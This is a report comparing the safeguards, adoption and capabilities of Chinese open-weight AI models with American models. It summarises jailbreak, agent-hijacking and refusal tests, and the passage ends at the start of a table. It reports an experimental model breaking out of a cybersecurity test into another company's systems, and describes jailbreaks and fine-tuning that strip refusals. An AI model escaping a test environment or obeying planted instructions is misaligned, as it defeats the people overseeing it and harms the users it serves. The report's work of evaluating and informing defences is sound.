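# Permissive foreign AI models and shared international safety standards

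## Safeguards, open weights and the countries where models are made

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model, run it and change it. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers run by its developer or an approved host, and customers can only send it requests and receive answers. Governments that want to stop AI from helping someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network have mostly put pressure on developers, but they can pressure only those in their own country. A rule for American laboratories does not bind a company in Hangzhou. If that company publishes a capable model that answers dangerous questions, people everywhere, including Americans, can download it.

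### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard here is any measure intended to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers of closed models use several together because each one sometimes fails.

Refusal training changes the model's own weights. Once a model can write fluent text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests it should turn down, so that it refuses to answer a question about making a nerve agent, for example. Refusal training is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or framing a request so that the model helps anyway.

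Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that run outside the main model. An input filter checks the user's request before the main model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A filter may catch a harmful request even when its wording gets past the main model. But many harmful projects consist of questions that look harmless one at a time, so developers also use software and staff to monitor each account's whole history for suspicious patterns. When they find a harmful pattern, the developer bans the account.

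Identity checks (a phone number, a payment card, proof of an employer) are meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts. They also make staged access possible, in which the developer gives a risky ability first to vetted people, such as engineers who repair vulnerable software, and to the public later or never. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (September 2026) that some providers offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

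The last layer of safeguards is the developer's ability to change or withdraw a model after release. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability, it can tighten the filters, retrain the model or switch it off, and the change reaches every user at once.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters, monitoring, bans and identity checks don't come with the download, because they were software and staff around the model on the developer's own computers. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but nobody has to run it. Staged access can delay publication, but it ends when the weights are uploaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of how governments and companies handle open-weight models, that such models "come with no undo button". The developer can delete the original file but can't withdraw the copies people have already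 downloaded.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that stays with a model when its weights are downloaded, because it is part of the weights. For the same reason, anyone who has the weights can undo it by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it a little more on new data. Özcan and colleagues judge that this changes the model's behaviour at minimal cost and effort. They also cite research indicating that well-meaning users can weaken refusal training by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service records may end up with one that refuses less than the version it downloaded, and standard evaluations often fail to detect the difference.

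Some developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but this probably does little to stop a determined user. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. Özcan and colleagues take this case to show that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what the licence permits.

All this applies to someone who runs the model alone, but most people rent access to the largest models from a hosting company because the hardware is expensive. The host can restore nearly all the safeguards that publication removed, including filters, monitoring, bans and identity checks. It can also limit what the model can access, which matters more as models become agents that run code and use files by themselves. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models,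 argued to Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat every use of an open model as unguarded. But each host decides for itself which safeguards to apply. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of traffic on a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, counted 131 hosting providers, up from 78 a year before. A user whom one host turns away can try another or buy the hardware.

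### Origin, openness and permissiveness

People arguing about "Chinese open models" tend to conflate three properties. The country of origin determines which government can give the developer orders, and openness determines whether the developer keeps any control after release. Permissiveness is how often the model, as people actually run it, helps with a dangerous request.

AI models exist in nearly every combination of origin and openness. The flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI are American and closed, but OpenAI also released the open-weight gpt-oss models in summer 2025. Meta led American open release for years with Llama. By December 2025 it was concentrating on closed models, and Mistral of France was the only major Western company sticking with openness, according to The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025). In autumn 2026, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and two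 American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Reflection, released open models that drew notice, according to a summary of Hugging Face's latest survey by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Meta's model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, carries the Apache licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use.

The best-known open Chinese families are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, the GLM models of Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax. Chinese developers used to be less open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Baidu kept its models closed before it began publishing the weights of some flagship models, and Hugging Face (2026) recorded Baidu's uploads rising from none in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. MiniMax also moved from closed to open models. Some Chinese models are still closed, such as Qwen3-Max,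 which Alibaba released in September 2025 without its weights. Chinese developers also run chatbots and paid services on their own servers. A person who uses DeepSeek this way is using a service whose filters and logs DeepSeek controls, even though the weights are free to download.

Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, but open AI models often don't. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. So outsiders can run and alter these models, but can't reproduce them or fully inspect how they were made.

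The origin of a model has also become less clear. Chinese laboratories first built many of their models on Meta's Llama, but American publishers now adapt Chinese models. Most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American publishers released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer survey. Whether a Chinese model that an American company has retrained and renamed still counts as Chinese depends on the purpose. It perhaps does when the concern is hidden flaws in the original training, but it plainly does not when the concern is which government can regulate the publisher.

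The security worry is about permissiveness, which currently correlates with a model's country of origin. In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) describes Chinese models as strict about politics, where Beijing requires censorship, but much laxer than American models about requests for things such as phishing kits or controlled drugs. Government tests of compliance rates are consistent with this. But a developer in Beijing could train refusals as thoroughly as one in San Francisco, and not all Western developers of open models have set high standards. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of dangerous capabilities, and that Meta had released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

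Open weights limit how much a developer's good training can achieve, because users can undo it. A copy of gpt-oss whose user has removed the refusals is American, open and permissive. A closed model can also be permissive if its developer trained it badly, but the developer can then fix it.

Permissive models also have legitimate users, because refusal training can't easily distinguish attackers from defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. Hall reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

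### How widely people use Chinese models

Nobody knows how many people or firms use Chinese models, because the use of a copy on a private server isn't reported to anyone. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. Available figures each measure something narrower than the total number of users, and they differ by an order of magnitude depending on what is counted.

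Adoption looks most lopsided when measured by downloads. Hugging Face reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on its site in the year to March 2026, the largest share of any country. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in August by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The Qwen figure looks inflated. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, traces it to Alibaba and gives Hugging Face's own statistic as 2.045 billion for 2026, which would still put Qwen far ahead.

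Download totals mostly reflect models far too small to worry security officials. Automated software tests inflate the totals by fetching the same small model repeatedly. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters make up 83 percent of all downloads in the site's history, 腾讯科技 notes, while those with over 100 billion make up 1 percent. The biggest Chinese releases of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters.

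Derivatives, the modified models that other people build and publish, are better evidence of who depends on whom. Qwen has over 170,000 of them, according to 凤凰网. In South Korea, which has serious AI companies of its own, 49.3 percent of the 1,845 models that local accounts published between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models, compared with 35.9 percent on American ones. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) takes these figures from a Korean think tank and adds that the Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023.

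Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, come closer to measuring work done. The usual source for token counts is OpenRouter. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, the site handled 210 trillion tokens in the week that ended on 22 November 2026. Six of its nine busiest models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of them, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that Chinese models received about 60 percent of the tokens US companies sent through the site in July.

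These numbers cover only one marketplace. Yicai Global warns that they leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps, which are most of the places where people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others often omit this warning. Fedasiuk, for example, writes that Chinese models went from one to 30 percent of "global AI workloads" in about a year. This is almost certainly the rise from 1.2 to nearly 30 percent that Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* credits to a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

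Counting tokens also gives too much weight to agents. An agent rereads its files and earlier steps each time it calls the model, and in October the average agentic request on OpenRouter ran to 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request. Users send much of this bulk traffic to cheap models. Open-weight models from all countries handled 78 percent of the site's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models received nearly three quarters of the spending.

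*美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports on a survey of 400 American corporate decision-makers, commissioned by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in September 2026. Chinese models received 89 percent of their companies' spending on open models. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 69 percent of all corporate AI spending in the same study, and open models shared the remainder with everything else. Kimi drew 61 percent of the open-model spending, while Qwen, which leads the download charts, drew 3 percent.

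Among customers of the business payments company Ramp that spend on AI, 6.1 percent paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* calls this measure an "imperfect proxy" and says that adoption of Chinese models is still very low and concentrated in firms that use AI intensively. The measure would miss a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Still, it fits what executives told Kulp (2026) in August for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, which was that companies were running many experiments but using little at scale. Together, this evidence suggests that Chinese models dominate among developers who choose open models and among heavy,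 price-sensitive users, but that the typical American office still pays an American company for AI.

### Why users choose open models

Price is the reason cited most often. In *U.S. Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Cost Pressures Mount*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, an OpenRouter analyst estimates that the leading Chinese open models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than comparable American ones. The article also describes Lindy, a start-up that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions of dollars within months.

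List prices exaggerate the saving somewhat. A million output tokens cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Claude Fable 5, about eleven times as much. On a software engineering test, 凤凰网 puts the cost of a whole task at $3.99 for the newer GLM-5.3 and $13.41 for Fable 5, with almost equal success. That gap, a little over threefold, is still large enough to influence a company's choice of model. Openness helps to hold prices down, since any host can offer the same model and undercut the others. But prices can still rise. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026.

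Open models also offer privacy, because a bank or hospital that runs one on its own servers sends its documents to no one. In Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026), Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that wanting to keep company data at home is a large part of the models' appeal outside the United States. This is compatible with the American worry that Chinese AI leaks data to Beijing, because the leak that Fedasiuk describes happens when someone uses a service on servers in China, where the law obliges companies to assist state intelligence. A downloaded copy on a machine in Frankfurt sends nothing to China in ordinary use. Users seem to understand the distinction. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people in which 71 percent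 of American and 87 percent of EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models, and over half said they would do so only on infrastructure outside China.

Freedom to adapt the model is the benefit that closed developers find hardest to match. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, built on a Chinese open model and trained it further for its own purposes. In the Menlo study that 观察者网 reports, only 10 percent of AI developers did such further training, and nine in ten of those relied on outside partners. Most corporate buyers, then, probably like having the option to adapt a model but choose based on price.

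Outside business, the balance shifts towards open weights. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Governments can fine-tune an open model on local data, under their own law and on domestic hardware, which Hugging Face presents as a matter of sovereignty. Scientists rely heavily on open weights because they need their own copy of a model to study how it works inside or to repeat an experiment next year on exactly the same model. At the latest round of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网.

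In conversation with Hall, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica adds a political argument, questioning whether only a few companies should hold the most powerful AI systems. Anyone who relies on a closed model depends on its owner's prices, rules and goodwill, and on the government that regulates the owner. Downloading a model avoids this dependence because no one can take the copy back.

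## How the safeguards of Chinese and American models compare in tests

Researchers test a model's safeguards by sending it harmful requests that it ought to refuse and counting how many it answers. The share it answers is its compliance rate. Many testers run the test twice, first with the requests in plain words and then with a jailbreak, because some models refuse a plain request but answer a disguised version. Another AI model usually grades the responses.

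Scores from different tests rarely agree, mostly because testers use different methods. Only some state a criminal purpose in each request. They may run the bare model on their own computers or use the developer's service with whatever filters it has, and they may ask for a single answer or set an agent to work on a task for hundreds of steps. These choices can make a model look strict or lax. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 looked strict in some tests and lax in others.

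### The first official measurement

The first official comparison came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI judged R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two presumably did no better.

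CAISI also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

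When a user jailbreaks a model, the victim is usually someone else, whereas the victim of a hijacking is the user. A company that buys AI therefore has a commercial reason to want a model that resists hijacking, but much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 test results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI therefore had little incentive to look for tests on which DeepSeek does well, but selection alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 94 to 8.

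Another objection is that CAISI's tests bypassed any filters around DeepSeek's own service, because CAISI ran the weights on local machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out. Those filters may not have helped much. Later that year Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, jailbroke DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own website, where DeepSeek claims to have a "risk control system". The model gave what Colville describes as accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives, and so did Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the same prompts. These trials were informal, with no fixed list of requests or count of failures, so they can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that DeepSeek's public service was not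 much safer than the model alone.

### Tests of models released in 2026

The comparison had become more complicated by July 2026, when CAISI published its full *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. This newer Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The testers made 30 cyberattack requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. They also tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best against it. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past the refusal often gained little.

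Nine months earlier, the same agency had found that R1-0528 answered nearly every request when given a common jailbreak. The two tests may not have used the same requests, and the models come from different companies. Still, GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can publish an open model that resists widely circulated jailbreaks.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to do the work of an attack without stating a bad purpose. In each task, it received a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and had to build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain control. CAISI gave each model up to 300 turns. Security engineers also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, but a safeguard that depends on users admitting criminal intent will mainly stop careless criminals.

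GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American models, and in more detail. The graders measured how much a model was willing to disclose and did not check whether its answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count against a model as heavily as a correct one, and the test can't establish how much the answers would help anyone.

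GLM-5.2's best results were in resisting hijacking. None of 31 public attacks worked on it, across four malicious tasks and with the attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. Paying customers have the most reason to demand improvement in this area, which may be why Z.ai made so much progress there.

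SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI developers handle risk, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, which has both medical and military applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

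CAISI found that Z.ai's model refused most requests and SaferAI found that it refused none, but the two groups asked for different things. The requests refused in CAISI's test had an openly malicious purpose. When CAISI asked for exploit development without stating a purpose, it also counted no refusals. Both results would make sense if Z.ai trained the model to react more to declared intent than to dangerous work. SaferAI's result for Claude also points to a problem for defenders, which Hugging Face ran into when it investigated that summer's break-in.

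Other government tests in 2026 met little resistance from Chinese models, although they were not designed to measure refusals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body) had already tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and safeguards barely hindered that work. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but its refusals did not last. Neither test gives an American score to compare with these results.

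The most detailed test of DeepSeek's newer safeguards comes from FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that tries to break models' defences. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but three attacks that need no technical expertise succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain. The quickest took an attacker about 15 minutes and the slowest about two and a half hours.

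A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, as CAISI saw with GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding after being jailbroken. Someone had already published the 15-minute attack on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

Struppek and colleagues present this as a danger of open weights, which nobody can repair after release. However, they ran their attacks through DeepSeek's official paid service, which the company controls and could have protected with a filter against an already public jailbreak. The failure looks more like neglect than a consequence of publishing the weights. The researchers did not run the same attacks on an American model, so their test shows that V4-Pro's refusals are easy to bypass but not how Chinese and American models compare.

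### Political refusals and refusals of dangerous help

In one comparison from August 2026, Chinese models were generally stricter than American ones. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in schools, seven of them general-purpose. The test included 250 requests that the researchers thought a classroom model should decline. Three of the four general-purpose Chinese models declined at least 94.7 percent of these requests, while the three American models declined between 39.5 and 50.4 percent.

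Much of the gap between the two groups of models comes from the list of content tested. The researchers, who work at universities and a state-backed laboratory in China, included content that is sensitive there, such as questions about how the state governs, official values, ethnicity and religion. An American developer has no reason to train a model to refuse most of that content. The rest of the list covered harms that people object to everywhere, such as invasions of privacy, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. The gap was 28.9 percentage points wider on the region-specific content than on the universal harms.

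The Chinese models also refused more of the requests involving universal harms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are simply more permissive. Perhaps the dangerous requests that might come up in a school are easier to recognise than CAISI's specialist questions about biology.

Jiang and colleagues then used 100 jailbreak prompts, and the ranking changed almost completely:

| Model | Developer's country | Refusal of plain requests (%) | Safety score under jailbreaks (%) |
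|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 97.0 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 94.7 | 43.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | China | 61.1 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 50.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 42.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 39.5 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 refused the fewest plainly worded harmful requests, but no jailbreak worked on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused nearly all of these requests but lost more than half its score under attack, which matches the direction of FAR.AI's finding, though not its size. Neither column divides the models neatly by country. Doubao, from ByteDance, matched GPT-5.4 under attack, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than two of the DeepSeek and GLM models. Every model answered nearly all the harmless questions on sensitive-sounding subjects, so the strict ones were not refusing everything.

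A second study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026), isolates the political part of the refusals. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, written in sets of three that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. One version concerned China, one a foreign democracy and one an invented place. Because everything else stayed the same, a model's general caution can't explain a difference in refusals within a set.

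The four main Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 percent of the requests about China, 24.0 percent of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about the invented country. Kimi, for example, wrote a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted a Chinese city, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more of the requests about China, 22.9 percent compared with none of those about the foreign democracy.

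The Chinese models most often refused requests to help mobilise people, turning down 59.7 percent of them, compared with 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the mobilisation requests even when the aim was to support the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in China's censorship of social media, which often leaves criticism up but removes calls to gather. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, but the study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, since training data or a company's own caution might have the same effect.

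These figures probably understate the restriction in Chinese. When the researchers repeated the requests in Chinese, 23 percent of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with about 2 percent in English. A test that counts only outright refusals would count these evasive answers as help.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a broader national difference, using 58 pairs of harmful requests, each with one political and one non-political request of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. With only eight models in the comparison, this difference could easily be chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models. There is therefore strong evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special subject, but only weak evidence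 that they refuse political requests in general more than American models do.

Even the Chinese models' political refusals could often be overcome by rewording the request. On a separate set of 144 requests about authoritarian politics, an automated program tried up to 64 rewordings of each request that a model had refused, without changing what it asked for. In English, the program got past 74.5 percent of the Chinese models' initial refusals. These attack results are preliminary, but across the ten models in the study, how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals withstood rewording.

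Refusing political questions and refusing to help with weapons may well serve different purposes for a developer. A company that wants to avoid trouble over political speech needs its chatbot to decline when an ordinary user asks a straightforward political question, and Chinese developers have mostly achieved this. Preventing weapons help is harder because the people who want it will keep trying, so the model has to keep refusing through dozens of attempts.

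### American models with weak safeguards

Not all American models are hard to break. UK AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and it found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of malicious requests, in every system whose safeguards it attacked. With these jailbreaks, the testers could extract forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

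The time needed to break the safeguards varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, asking both for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It doesn't name the systems, so readers can't use the result to rank companies or countries.

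Seven hours may be long enough for a developer that hosts its own model to spot a determined group of attackers. The protection also depends on the subject. The institute often found it much easier to get help with misuse outside biology, even from the same model.

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the weaker American systems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. Gemini's record elsewhere is mixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second to last under attack in the classroom test, but in the study by Liu and colleagues it was one of only two models that both refused often and held firm. In *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and elsewhere, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.06 percent on standard safety tests, just behind GPT-5.2's leading 91.59 percent. The related paper, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), concludes that a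 model's safety varies with the language, the type of material and the test.

There is much less evidence about open American models, which would best separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. CAISI's 2025 comparison included gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives only the combined figure of 8 percent for the American models. If that is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the requests, far below R1-0528's 94 percent. CAISI's 2026 assessment of safeguards compared open Chinese models only with closed American ones, so any difference it found could be due to nationality or openness.

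Liu and colleagues included Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B but grouped it with a small Qwen model, and the pair refused political requests less often than the main Chinese models did. We can infer almost nothing from this about how Llama handles a request for a weapon. Given what Özcan and colleagues found about Meta's open releases, it would be unwise to assume gpt-oss is typical of American open models.

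### What explains the differences

A developer's nationality predicts which topics its model treats as sensitive. The jump from 24.0 to 86.1 percent when a request moves to China is the clearest national effect in any of these studies. Nationality is a poorer predictor of whether a model will give dangerous help. GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks that would have been expected to work on an older DeepSeek model, and two Chinese models can differ about as much as the average Chinese model differs from the average American one.

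Openness explains more than is apparent from the jailbreak tests, because it determines which safeguards are present. In its 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters the public gets and the Chinese models without filters, as they would run on a user's own machine. The tests fairly represent what each user would face, but they are a poor way to compare Z.ai's refusal training with Anthropic's.

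CAISI's ability tests offer a rough way to separate the effects of refusal training and filters. CAISI switched off the American companies' filters for these tests but left the refusal training in place. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the exploit-development tasks. Their refusal training evidently did not stop them from building exploits either, or at least not often enough to hold down their scores. Much of what blocks such work in the public versions of closed models must therefore be in the outer layers, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

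A company's effort on safety seems to explain most of the remaining variation. UK AISI reached this conclusion after working with several leading developers on their defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition, differences in ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute's experts broke open-weight models quickly, and they broke some closed models from less well-defended providers about as quickly.

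Effort is hard to confirm as an explanation, however, because the test results don't include what each company spent on safety, and inferring the spending from the results would be circular. Companies' visible decisions are better evidence. DeepSeek left a known jailbreak working on its own service from one model to the next. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both companies are Chinese and publish their weights, so neither origin nor openness can explain the difference.

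The tests suggest that a developer's effort best explains how well its model resists jailbreaks and hijacking as released, and that openness best explains the gap on work such as exploit development, where closed developers rely on filters. A direct test would give the same requests to gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and a closed American model with its filters turned off, and would be cheap by these agencies' standards.

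CAISI did not test models with their refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open model. The difference between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 matters to someone using a jailbreak from the internet, but it mostly disappears for someone who fine-tunes the refusals away.

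## How far open foreign models trail the most capable closed ones

A model that answers every dangerous question does little harm if its answers don't work. Once jailbroken, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with nearly all of CAISI's malicious requests, but it scored 36 percent on one cyber benchmark CAISI used in 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66 percent. Weak safeguards become more dangerous as the models improve. How soon that happens depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

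UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 also had strong exploit-building ability. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

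After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how an attacker could use this delay. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated Firefox browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and built working exploits for six Firefox releases. A victim would only have had to load a web page. A five-month lag therefore gives little protection to an organisation that takes six months to install updates.

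### Turning test scores into months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to give an open model and closed ones the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one, and count the months between their releases. UK AISI uses roughly this method. CAISI first puts all models on a single scale, which lets it combine many benchmarks.

CAISI adapted its scale from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance of success then depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

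odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has odds of 1, so it succeeds half the time. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of tasks at some level of difficulty. Its odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5 and solves 2.5 out of every 3.5 tasks, or about 71 percent. The same 400 points would raise a model that solves 1 percent of tasks to only about 9 percent.

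On this scale, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

To convert points to months, CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date and fits a straight line through them. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' lines. The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the leading models began to improve twice as fast, an open model that stayed six months behind would be twice as many points behind.

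Using a single score also means assuming that the same tasks are hard for every model. A model that is excellent at maths and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither ability well, so CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks.

### The estimates since 2025

Most of the regular estimates come from UK AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI collects its findings on this subject in *Open-weight models*. UK AISI's latest figure comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Where a tester named a closed model that matched the open one but didn't estimate the lag, the table gives the time between the two models' releases.

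| Date of estimate | Tester | Open models | Ability | Lag in months |
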